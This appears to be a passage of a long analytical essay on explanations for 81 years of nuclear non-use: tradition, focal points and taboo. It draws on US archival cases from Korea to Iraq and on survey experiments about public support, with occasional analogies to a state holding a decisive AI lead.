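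Paul thinks that states can abandon the tradition if circumstances compel them. Writing in 2010, he worried that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions for nuclear use to include stopping terrorists and hostile states from getting weapons of mass destruction. He also cites a December 2002 poll in which six in ten Americans would have accepted a nuclear response if Saddam Hussein had ordered chemical or biological attacks on American troops. He does not expect democracy to be a reliable safeguard either. He quotes the political scientist Alexander Downes, who found that democratic leaders face few or no consequences for killing large numbers of civilians in a long and costly war, and that voters turn against wars mainly when they think they cannot win.

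*Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (Costlow 2024) examines the political reasons an adversary might have for restraint, so that American officials can design threats that strengthen those reasons. For instance, a government that fears isolation might respond better to a warning that it would lose its last trading partners than to a threat against its missile silos.

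Paul's tradition is hard to separate from a taboo because a country's reputation can depend on other people's moral beliefs, as America's did in the 1950s. *Nuclear Shibboleths* observes that damage to reputation follows the same bright line as the taboo. The two explanations differ most clearly over small weapons. People who object only to the horrendous effects of nuclear weapons should object much less to a tiny explosion that kills a few soldiers in a desert, while people who hold a taboo should object to that too.

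A tradition also takes time to form, so it cannot explain the first decisions not to use nuclear weapons. Schelling did not recall anyone in Washington in 1950 worrying much about spoiling a future tradition of non-use. In September 1964, however, President Johnson told Americans, "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," and called any decision to use nuclear weapons a political one of the highest order. Schelling reads this as a claim that the United States had an investment in those 19 years of restraint that a single nuclear strike would destroy.

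### Schelling's focal point

Schelling's own explanation is about how enemies agree on limits when they can barely talk to each other. He developed the main idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. In one of his experiments, he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose noon because it stands out and each person can expect the other to notice that, even though 11.40 would work just as well. An answer that people converge on for this reason is a *focal point*.

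Schelling applies this to war in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. Enemies bargain over how they will fight as well as who will win, mostly through their actions. Actions can convey little detail, so the limits have to be simple. "No nuclears" is simple, but a rule that allowed some would raise endless questions about how many, how close to a village and how desperate the situation had to be. Schelling asks, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?"

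The Korean War had other limits of this kind. American aircraft never bombed air bases in China, and the unspoken rule was that Chinese bombing raids had to start from North Korea. Chinese aircraft from Manchuria followed it by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their American targets. Schelling's other example is poison gas. Both sides had it in the Second World War, and each could follow a rule of "no gas" without negotiating. A 1925 treaty had already banned gas, but Schelling thinks it gave the two sides only an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and that the threat of the other side using gas too was what enforced it.

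The size of an explosion does not require the line between nuclear and conventional weapons to be where it is. By the end of the 1950s the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Sheer destructiveness, which CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, gives as the reason for the gap between the two kinds of weapon, cannot fully explain it if even the smallest nuclear weapons are set apart. Schelling asks why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should be so different from the same power in ordinary explosives, and answers that everybody knows the difference. He points out that "conventional" can mean either ordinary or established by convention, as if people had agreed on it.

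Such a convention can sustain itself. If every leader believes that war becomes far more dangerous once the first nuclear weapon is used, and expects other leaders to believe it too, each will be reluctant to go first, whatever the belief was based on. If someone did go first, all of them would expect rapid escalation, and that expectation would make escalation more likely. But a leader who wanted to escape the convention would have a reason to break it early. Schelling says that if the United States had wanted to use nuclear weapons whenever they were convenient, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, to stop people from regarding them as special.

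Schelling also leaves room for morality, and he gives the taboo much of the credit for non-use and calls it a treasure. He recalls a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy experts rejected it unanimously and without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. Some of them may have been protecting a useful boundary, but people with only that motive can usually explain it. Their reaction looks more like the unthinking refusal that Tannenwald calls a taboo.

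### Tannenwald's reply

Tannenwald accepts that a ban on all nuclear weapons was easy to agree on and recognise, but she objects that focal points are "not natural or intrinsic". They depend on culture, politics and who the actors are, so people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it each time someone built a smaller bomb.

In the 1950s a different limit on nuclear weapons was possible. Many military people believed that a weapon is morally neutral and that only its use can be right or wrong. On this view, the obvious limit would have been between soldiers and civilians, and firing a nuclear shell at a column of tanks would have been permitted. The American general James Gavin predicted in 1958 that nuclear weapons would become conventional because of their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling. In Tannenwald's account, this did not happen because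 protesters and governments stigmatised the bomb, not because of the technology.

Schelling hardly claims that the line was obvious from the start, so this argument, though good against anyone who does, has little force against him. He credits the Korean War with setting the decisive precedent. The disagreement is about how much of the line came from campaigners and how much from enemies who watched each other hold back. Both probably mattered. A complicated rule might not have survived the first desperate battle, however many people campaigned for it, and Dulles could easily have abolished a simple rule that nobody cared about.

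The origin of a convention also matters less once it exists. Most people don't know why their country drives on the right, but they still do it. But nuclear restraint is harder to maintain than a rule of the road. A driver who switches sides alone will crash, whereas a nuclear state that breaks the convention alone might win its war if its enemy cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it needs some further reason to hold back.

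### When holding back pays

That reason could be the future consequences. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers. It comes from the standard theory of repeated games, not from Paul or Schelling.

Imagine several states that could each use a certain weapon in any period. All of them hold back as long as nobody has used it, and if one state does, the others stop holding back for good. Let *g* be what a state would gain at once by using the weapon. Let *v* be what the others' continued restraint is worth to it in each later period. States care less about later periods than about the present, so let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives the next period compared with this one. The period after that gets a weight of δ², and so on. A state that uses the weapon therefore loses

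δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … = δ*v*/(1 − δ).

The state holds back if *g* is less than this sum. With *v* = 10 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 90, so the state would turn down an immediate gain nearly nine times as large as the value of one period of the others' restraint. With *v* = 1, the threshold falls to 9, and the state would stop holding back for a much smaller gain. The threshold also falls if the state cares less about the future. With *v* = 10 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is 10.

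A state far ahead of its rivals may well have a low *v*. Its rivals' restraint is valuable mainly because of the harm it prevents, and a state that could block their attacks or disable their weapons would lose little if they stopped holding back. Its lead might also raise *g*, because weaker opponents would have to concede more.

The threshold could stay high for two reasons. First, the leader might need the others for something else. If breaking the rule also meant losing trade and alliances worth 5 in every later period, the threshold would rise from 9 to 54. This loss corresponds to Paul's reputation cost. Second, the lead might be temporary. If *v* would be 1 for five periods and 10 ever after, because rivals were going to catch up, the threshold would be about 57. But if the leader could use its advantage to stop them from ever catching up, *v* would stay low, which is why a decisive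 strategic advantage is much more worrying than an ordinary lead.

The assumption that the other states never return to restraint is harsh. Schelling asked whether the tradition could have mended itself if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, and answered that we do not know. People might have been so horrified that the taboo grew stronger, or they might have concluded that nuclear weapons were effective and even saved lives. If the other states returned to restraint after one period, the state in the original example would lose only 9 instead of 90. A state that cares only about its own interests therefore loses less by breaking a restraint that recovers quickly. Tannenwald expects a taboo to survive a violation, but such a taboo needs people who refuse to break it even when breaking it would serve their interests.

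The calculation doesn't determine which rule the states will follow, since it would work equally well for "no nuclear weapons on cities" or "no more than ten". Schelling's argument explains why they would settle on the simplest rule.

### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations can account for 81 years of non-use, so only their other predictions can distinguish between them. The table compares the explanations with Tannenwald's taboo.

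| Explanation | What should make nuclear use more likely | A small strike on isolated troops of a state that cannot retaliate | What leaders should talk about in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and low usefulness | An enemy with no means of retaliation and no nuclear ally, or a target that conventional bombs cannot destroy | Acceptable if it would work better than the alternatives | Retaliation, escalation, allies, targets and stocks of bombs |
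| Paul's tradition | Stakes high enough to outweigh a damaged reputation | Tempting, because less damage should mean less outrage | What other states would think, and whether they would copy |
| Schelling's focal point | Signs that other states no longer expect the limit to hold | Unwise, because one small exception would destroy the only obvious limit | Where the fighting would stop after the first nuclear weapon |
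| Tannenwald's taboo | A weaker belief that nuclear use is wrong | Wrong, even if it would work and nobody could respond | Their own moral objections, or other people's as an obstacle |

The luck explanation is left out because it makes no prediction about deliberate choices. It predicts that the archives will contain many near-disasters, and that small changes in who was on duty or in office could have ended the record of non-use.

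Another way to test these explanations is to look at when restraint grew. If deterrence explains restraint, it should have grown as each state became more vulnerable, and it should be weakest towards countries that cannot retaliate. If a tradition or convention explains it, restraint should have grown with each year of non-use, and leaders should mention those years, as Johnson did. If Tannenwald is right, restraint should have followed changes in public belief, including in countries that were in no danger of retaliation.

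Different explanations can be right for different cases. Schelling thought the prospect of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons against each other, but that their restraint towards non-nuclear states had different motives. The most informative cases are those in which retaliation was unlikely, nuclear weapons would have been useful, and someone recorded the discussion. Experiments can reveal more by varying the likelihood of retaliation and the usefulness of the weapon one at a time.

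Deterrence would not restrain a state with a decisive lead in AI, and Paul's tradition of non-use would restrain it only while it needed partners or expected its rivals to catch up. On Schelling's view, states would also need a limit on AI coercion as simple as "no nuclear weapons". Such a limit will be hard to find because a cyberattack can be as small or large as the attacker likes.

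## What leaders did when retaliation was unlikely

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It later fought opponents that had none in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. These cases are the closest historical match for a government with a large lead in AI, because American leaders had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. They still faced some risk after the Soviet Union got the bomb in August 1949. President Eisenhower worried about Soviet air attacks on Japan while he considered using nuclear weapons in Korea.

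The evidence varies in quality. An official wrote up Eisenhower's secret discussions of Korea within about a week of each meeting, but much of the evidence about Vietnam comes from memoirs by, and interviews with, people who had reputations to protect.

### The American monopoly

The political scientist George Quester wrote a book about why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to preserve that monopoly. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, names threats and preventive war as the two ways the United States could have tried. Washington did not start a preventive war or use the bomb to force large concessions from the Soviet Union. Its clearest nuclear signal came during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, when Truman sent two squadrons of B-29 bombers to Europe. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean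 War* (Dingman 1988) notes that the ones Truman sent could not carry atomic weapons. American statesmen doubted at the time that the bombers had helped to settle the crisis.

Military weakness explains part of this restraint. The United States had only about 250 bombs in 1949. Even in June 1950, by Dingman's account, American planners thought they would need three months to bomb the Soviet Union into submission, because they lacked forward bases and fuel supplies overseas. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The report estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the Soviet people's will, and might even unite them.

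Politics also made threats hard to believe. Many of the early quarrels with Moscow were about who would govern Eastern Europe, and few Americans wanted another world war over that. The monopoly also didn't seem about to end, and a government that thinks it has years left has less reason to do something drastic. Forecasts of when other countries would get the bomb were a crucial influence on policy, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Fay (2014), in *The only completely safe course*, describes a series of intelligence estimates that put the Soviet bomb some way off.

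In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, the historian Alex Wellerstein gives Truman much of the credit for early American restraint with nuclear weapons. In his account, Truman probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base and did not know that a second bomb would follow within days. He ordered a halt to the bombings after Nagasaki partly because he feared he had lost control of the weapon. When military leaders pressed him for custody of the bombs in July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he refused and told them that "this isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women and children.

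That meeting was secret, so Truman was not performing for voters, but he was trying to win an argument about who should hold the bombs, and moral language helped him. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) mentions decisions that fit less well with an anti-nuclear president, such as Truman's support for nuclear testing and the hydrogen bomb. His revulsion was probably sincere, but nothing tested it severely before 1950, since no American army was facing defeat.

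The American nuclear monopoly is a weaker precedent for AI than it first looks, because the United States could do terrible damage to the Soviet Union but could not quickly disarm it or protect Europe from it. American restraint therefore gives little indication of what a government would do if it could win quickly and safely.

### The case for striking first

Some Americans wanted to attack while the United States had the advantage. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the air war against Japan, argued in it that an enemy commits an act of war as soon as it builds a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would count as defence. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the nuclear tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its "traditional attitudes" towards what counts as aggression, so that it could attack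 before an enemy did. Gentile found that the Joint Chiefs forwarded the board's report to the White House with the passages on preventive war marked for Truman's attention. They called preventive war a political decision for the president and did not argue against it.

The argument for preventive war became public in the summer of 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start "a war to compel cooperation for peace". Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, said that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The head of the air force removed him from his post.

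TIME's *Background For War* (1950) gave the arguments for and against war with the Soviet Union. The case for war was that America's effective superiority would never be greater, and that the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred atomic bombs, enough to destroy the main centres of American industry. The case against was that the Soviet Union probably already had 10 to 60 bombs, and that attacking its factories would not destroy the ones it had hidden. The Soviet army would also take Western Europe, which was worth more to Moscow than everything the United States could bomb.

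Gentile attributes the rejection of preventive war largely to an American ideal of never striking first, and to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile cautions that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the late 1940s, when the military was planning mainly to win a war.

The relevant norm was older than the nuclear taboo and forbade aggression with any weapon. Anderson and the Bikini board took the trouble to redefine aggression, which suggests that this norm had some influence, since otherwise they could have recommended aggression openly. But the practical objection in TIME would probably have been enough to defeat their proposals. If a government had AI that could find and disable a rival's hidden weapons, that objection would disappear. The only restraint left would be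 the norm against aggression, which Anderson and the board had already found a way around by 1947.

### Korea under Truman

On the first evening of the Korean War, Truman asked whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, said they could with atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war. Dingman notes that nobody present objected. In July, the director of the CIA suggested that Truman ask the United Nations to approve the use of the bomb, but Truman declined. The Joint Chiefs set aside a proposal to make atomic weapons available to General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the field. They doubted MacArthur's judgement, put Europe first and did not want to use the bomb where it might not be decisive.

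China's entry into the war in November made the military need for the bomb much greater, but objections to using it also multiplied. The Joint Chiefs said that the stockpile was too small to use in Asia and that Korea had few good targets. They also mentioned world opinion and the risk of a wider war. A State Department official warned that people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning" and would condemn its use even if conventional bombs could have done the same damage. American diplomats at the United Nations heard complaints that Washington would use mass destruction on Asians but not on Europeans. *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), a memorandum from Canada's Department of External Affairs, argued that using the bomb would endanger the Western alliance and waste the "ultimate strategic weapon in an area of secondary importance".

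The moral objections come mostly from later recollections. Truman recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. General Matthew Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur in April 1951, wrote in the 1960s that using nuclear weapons for anything short of retaliation or national survival would be "the ultimate in immorality". But in 1951 Washington had authorized him to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. That spring Truman also gave the military custody of a small number of bombs. Wellerstein interprets this as part of an unspoken bargain for the military's support when Truman dismissed MacArthur.

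Even the lack of targets is hard to interpret. Tannenwald points out that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to see good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it tended to see none. Hardly anyone said that the targets were excellent but that bombing them would be wrong. An American wartime study, *The 66th CCF Army at Taechon, Korea, as an Atomic Target* (Nautilus Institute, 2012), concluded that a single bomb could have destroyed a Chinese army camped around one village on the night of 25 November 1950, if the army was where intelligence sources placed it. But the study rated that intelligence low. An exercise in the autumn of 1951 confirmed that large groups of enemy troops were hard to find in time.

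Tannenwald suggests that Truman's dislike of the bomb slowed preparations for using it on the battlefield, so a moral inhibition later looked like a practical obstacle. This is plausible, but a small stockpile reserved for war with the Soviet Union would also have slowed those preparations.

### Korea under Eisenhower

Eisenhower had more bombs than Truman and fewer scruples about using them. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published minutes of his National Security Council meetings, with some passages missing. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on 11 February he suggested the area around Kaesong, which was full of enemy troops, as a good target for small atomic weapons. If the allies objected, he said, Washington might ask them for three or more extra divisions instead.

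Eisenhower's generals were more doubtful, for military reasons. At a meeting with the State Department in late March, General Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, said that Communist troops had dug in along a 150-mile front, and that recent tests showed that soldiers in good trenches could survive close to an atomic explosion. American forces were more exposed because they depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, Paul Nitze of the State Department added that a disappointing result would reduce the value of the whole stockpile, and that the Soviet Union might "retaliate in kind". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting* (1953) records that on 31 March a civilian adviser urged Eisenhower to use a couple of atomic bombs in Korea anyway. Eisenhower replied that perhaps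 they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious.

The council returned to the question in May to plan in case the peace talks broke down. The military now said that any operation outside Korea would need a considerable number of atomic weapons to succeed. Eisenhower thought atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional shells against the Chinese dugouts. Acting Secretary of State Walter Bedell Smith warned that NATO would probably fall apart for a time. But he predicted that if the United States won quickly, many of its friends would "climb back on the victorious bandwagon", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

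A week later the council accepted the Joint Chiefs' plan for a wider war, which included using atomic bombs, as a general guide if the United States had to expand its effort. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) quotes no one as saying this would be wrong. Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" was that Soviet aircraft would attack Japan's almost defenceless cities. The plan was for the following year, and China accepted armistice terms within weeks, so he never had to decide whether to carry it out.

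Tannenwald concludes that Eisenhower and Dulles seemed far more concerned about the taboo than about Soviet retaliation. Their remarks in February and March support her much more than the May minutes do, because the president's main worry when the council came closest to a decision was Soviet intervention. A quick victory would also have mostly repaired the political damage that Smith described, which sounds more like the harm to reputation that Paul describes than the breaking of a taboo. The taboo may still have mattered by delaying a decision until China gave way, as Tannenwald argues.

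Three more crises followed in Asia: the 1954 siege of the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and confrontations in 1954–55 and 1958 over small islands off the Chinese coast. Tannenwald reports that Dulles still saw the taboo as an unfortunate restriction on his freedom to use small nuclear weapons. General James Gavin, who had promoted such weapons, thought the French lost at Dien Bien Phu partly because nobody was ready to use them. China's alliance with the Soviet Union gave Washington another reason for caution.

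Race came up again when the National Security Council discussed stationing nuclear weapons in South Korea later in the 1950s. A memorandum from the National Security Archive contains a warning that people across Asia identified such weapons with "the hated doctrine of white supremacy". The objection was about reputation, but it would have had no force unless Asians saw a moral wrong.

### Vietnam

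In Vietnam, the United States had plenty of nuclear weapons and targets for them. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He recalled very little fear that the Soviet Union or China would respond with nuclear weapons.

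Officials did fear a wider war, in which China sent its army to help North Vietnam and the United States might have to use nuclear weapons to stop it. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs argued that nuclear attacks would be much more likely than conventional ones to stop the Chinese. McNamara later said that such advice had appalled him. In February 1965 Under Secretary of State George Ball told Johnson that using nuclear weapons against China would put almost irresistible pressure on the Soviet Union to join the war, and would expose the United States to the charge that it would use them only against people who were not white.

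Other records suggest that officials had stopped weighing whether to use nuclear weapons. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to make faster progress in the Vietnam War. The last, which he marked "virtually unthinkable", was to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland with small nuclear weapons. In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen also called atomic weapons unthinkable, apparently without discussing them.

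Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, informally tested this attitude in 1965 by describing imaginary weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles and have "only conventional effects on the target". In another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners found the ideas technically intriguing but rejected every one. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in anger, regardless of its location or effects.

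If Cohen's account is accurate, it is evidence against the idea that leaders held back only because nuclear weapons do so much damage. It fits Tannenwald's taboo, but also Schelling's argument that only a limit with no exceptions will hold. However, Cohen was writing years later, disappointed that his pitch had failed, and nobody he pitched to could have ordered a nuclear attack.

When North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak. President Johnson kept asking his commanders to assure him that they could hold the base with conventional forces, because he did not want to have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He may have thought using them would be wrong or dreaded the uproar it would cause.

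Richard Nixon had fewer moral doubts about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive bombing of North Vietnam, the mining of its harbours and possibly nuclear attacks on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, apparently opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because Nixon might lose the 1972 election as a result. Tannenwald concludes that other people's belief in the taboo restrained Nixon, although he did not share it.

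Duck Hook is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because most of the plan was conventional and the protesters were marching against the war as a whole. The protests might have stopped the plan even if it had contained no nuclear option. Tannenwald also thinks Nixon would probably have used small nuclear weapons if he could have kept their use secret, as he did the bombing of Cambodia. If she is right, a norm that works through public outrage would do little to restrain a leader who could act in secret. Secrecy is easier with a cyberattack than with a nuclear weapon.

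### Iraq, the Falklands and Afghanistan

The 1991 war against Iraq was an easier test of the taboo because the United States and its allies expected to win without nuclear weapons, though they had nearly a thousand on ships in the Persian Gulf. When Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked about nuclear options in October 1990, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered, "we're not going to let that genie loose". Powell may have meant that nuclear use was wrong, or that it would set a precedent the United States would regret. An army planner told reporters that the country would lose the moral high ground if it used a nuclear weapon, which mattered partly because the coalition against Iraq was fragile.

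The most informative decision came in December, when President Bush privately ruled out nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons. American officials kept hinting publicly at a nuclear response because Bush still wanted Iraq to fear one. Prudence alone could explain his choice, since the United States had overwhelming conventional forces, but he gave up the option in advance, when experts feared that chemical attacks would cause heavy American casualties.

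The cases outside the United States add less. Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation does not explain why Britain used no nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or why the Soviet Union used none to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. She cites no British or Soviet documents on either decision. Britain was trying to free the people of the Falklands, and it won within months by conventional means. The Soviet Union was fighting scattered guerrillas and could withdraw without endangering its survival. Either government could have held back for practical reasons, without considering morality. Both wars are consistent with a taboo, but they are weak evidence for one until someone can show what the two governments discussed.

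### What a non-event can prove

Historians have to explain why leaders did not use nuclear weapons, when any of several causes could have been enough to prevent it. In late 1950, either the shortage of bombs or Truman's conscience might have stopped him on its own. Because both were present, historians cannot tell from the outcome which one was necessary.

Non-use by itself is also weak evidence that a norm helped to restrain leaders. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it is equally likely at the start that a norm helped and that prudence alone restrained them, and that the chance of non-use in any one of these conflicts was 99 percent with a norm and 90 percent without one. Five independent cases of non-use would raise the probability of a norm only from 50 percent to about 62 percent. A document can be much stronger evidence. If a certain kind of secret remark was ten times as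 likely to turn up with a norm as without one, finding one would raise the probability from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

Documents can mislead because officials choose arguments that will persuade the people in the room. In March 1953 Nitze told the Joint Chiefs that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using atomic weapons in Korea, and that the question was whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. The next year he wrote to a friend that nuclear weapons were "offensive to all morality". A historian with only the minutes would conclude that only practical considerations mattered to him. Recollections can err in the opposite direction, when a former official remembers a practical decision as a moral one. McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with the restraint in Vietnam and that he and his colleagues simply thought nuclear use was wrong. Tannenwald,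 whose theory McNamara's account would support, finds it implausible that world opinion played no part.

Her case is strongest for the 1960s. The aide's list, the elder statesmen's meeting and Cohen's reception all suggest that people had ruled out nuclear use before they weighed its disadvantages. The case is weakest for the monopoly years and for May 1953, when military and diplomatic reasons seem enough to explain why nuclear weapons weren't used. So the norm appears to have made a real difference, but mostly by keeping leaders from seriously considering nuclear use rather than by stopping a president who had decided he needed it.

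No case combines a strong norm, a desperate need for nuclear weapons, and no fear of a wider war. In Korea, the need was great but the norm was new, and the National Security Council accepted a plan to use the bomb. In the 1991 Gulf War, the norm was strong, but the United States did not need nuclear weapons to win. Vietnam comes closest. The United States accepted defeat there without using nuclear weapons, but for most of the war its leaders also feared a larger war with China.

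## What publics, officials and AI models choose in experiments

Experimenters can vary one reason for restraint while holding the others fixed, which historians cannot do. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a story that differ in one detail, so a difference between the groups' answers should come from that detail. One version might make a nuclear strike twice as likely to work as a conventional one. People who hold a taboo should hardly respond to such a change.

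### How much advantage it takes

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack had a 90 percent chance of success. About a fifth of respondents preferred it when the conventional attack had the same chance, and about half did when the conventional attack had only a 45 percent chance.

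The first result is evidence of a real aversion. The attacks were equally deadly and equally likely to work, so people indifferent to the kind of weapon should have split about evenly, but most avoided the nuclear one. The second result shows that many would set this aversion aside for a large enough advantage. Press, Sagan and Valentino conclude that the public's aversion is weak and has few features of a taboo. But their scenario was very favourable to nuclear use, because the enemy was a terrorist group about to get a nuclear weapon.

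Two of the three researchers then tested whether Americans would repeat the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample a news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. As Stanford News (2017) describes it, the president could send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. The march would kill 20,000 Americans. The nuclear weapon would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in one version and 2 million in another. A third version replaced the nuclear weapon with conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

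According to War on the Rocks, more people preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians than preferred the ground war, whether the strike was nuclear or conventional. Washington Monthly reports that almost half preferred even the strike that would kill 2 million, and that 59 percent would approve of it afterwards. So roughly a tenth of respondents would not have chosen this strike but would have accepted it from a president. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino conclude that Americans have probably not developed a taboo against using nuclear weapons or against killing civilians. Support for the conventional strike suggests that the taboo against killing civilians is at least as weak as the one against using nuclear weapons.

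*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. In autumn 2024, they gave 2,957 Americans versions of the Iran story that varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. In the story, the United States would win the war anyway, so the bomb would only end it sooner and save soldiers' lives. When the story gave no American death toll, about one person in seven chose the nuclear strike. When 100 soldiers would die, more than a fifth did. When 40,000 would die, half chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 36 percent of a separate group chose one that would kill 2 million.

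When American losses were below 8,000, support for using the bomb was similar whether it would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to *psychic numbing*, the tendency of people's feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims. Support also depended on more than the number of American lives saved. A strike that saved 8,000 soldiers was more popular when it reduced expected deaths from 8,000 to none than from 20,000 to 12,000.

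The list of options also affected support. Later in the survey, everyone could choose between the ground war and both nuclear strikes. Overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose among people who had first considered only the larger strike, apparently because the smaller one now looked moderate. Among those who had started with the smaller strike, support barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. An official who draws up a president's options could therefore make a nuclear strike look more acceptable by adding a worse one.

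Slovic and colleagues think the steady rise in support counts against a taboo, and it does count against one that everybody shares. But half of the respondents refused to use the bomb even to save 40,000 of their own country's soldiers, which is hard to explain as a mild preference. The average seems to combine people who would never use a nuclear weapon in this war with others who would use one quite readily.

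### Moral reasons for using the bomb

Punitive attitudes help predict who would choose a nuclear strike. Slovic and colleagues scored respondents on eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Over 40 percent of this punitive group would have used a nuclear weapon to save only 100 soldiers. Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5 against 20.6 percent), but there was almost no gap between Republicans and Democrats who were equally punitive.

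Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein argued in a 2020 article, *Greater Goods*, that people can support nuclear use for moral reasons, and that researchers were wrong to treat this support as a lack of morality. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that a country owes more to its own soldiers than to strangers, so they can see a nuclear strike on an aggressor as a moral duty. This complicates the debate between Tannenwald and her critics, because evidence that people reason morally about nuclear weapons doesn't show that they hold a taboo. It would also complicate a campaign against AI coercion, since a government that used AI to force a hostile neighbour to back down could say it was protecting its own people and punishing an aggressor.

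Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery objected to the design of the Iran survey. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated the conventional bombing version with different questions and found that Americans were less willing to accept the killing of civilians when prompted to think about law and ethics. Their version may be more realistic, because a president's lawyers would probably raise the subject. But people who have to be reminded of a rule do not take it for granted the way they would a taboo. In a later survey by Carpenter, the public, including serving soldiers and veterans, wanted stronger nuclear norms and safeguards, according to UMass Amherst, though people can want a rule in general and still make an exception to it in a particular war.

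Learning about the consequences of nuclear attacks also reduces support for them. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) summarises an experiment by Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells, in which a representative sample of Americans became less supportive of a nuclear attack after reading a vivid account of its effects. An explicit risk of nuclear retaliation had a similar effect. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023), American and British participants considered how to respond to a fictional Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Support for nuclear retaliation was a third lower among those who had learned that a nuclear war could cool the planet's climate. Fear therefore explains some of the public's restraint, but these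 experiments do not cleanly separate fear from moral objection.

### Publics outside the United States

Americans are not unusual among citizens of nuclear-armed democracies. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and did not find a firm taboo against nuclear use in any of the four. In Lawfare, Joshua Schwartz describes experiments in the United States and India in which 37 to 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use against targets such as Iran or a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory. Support was no lower for an attack by an allied or partner country than for one by the respondents' own country.

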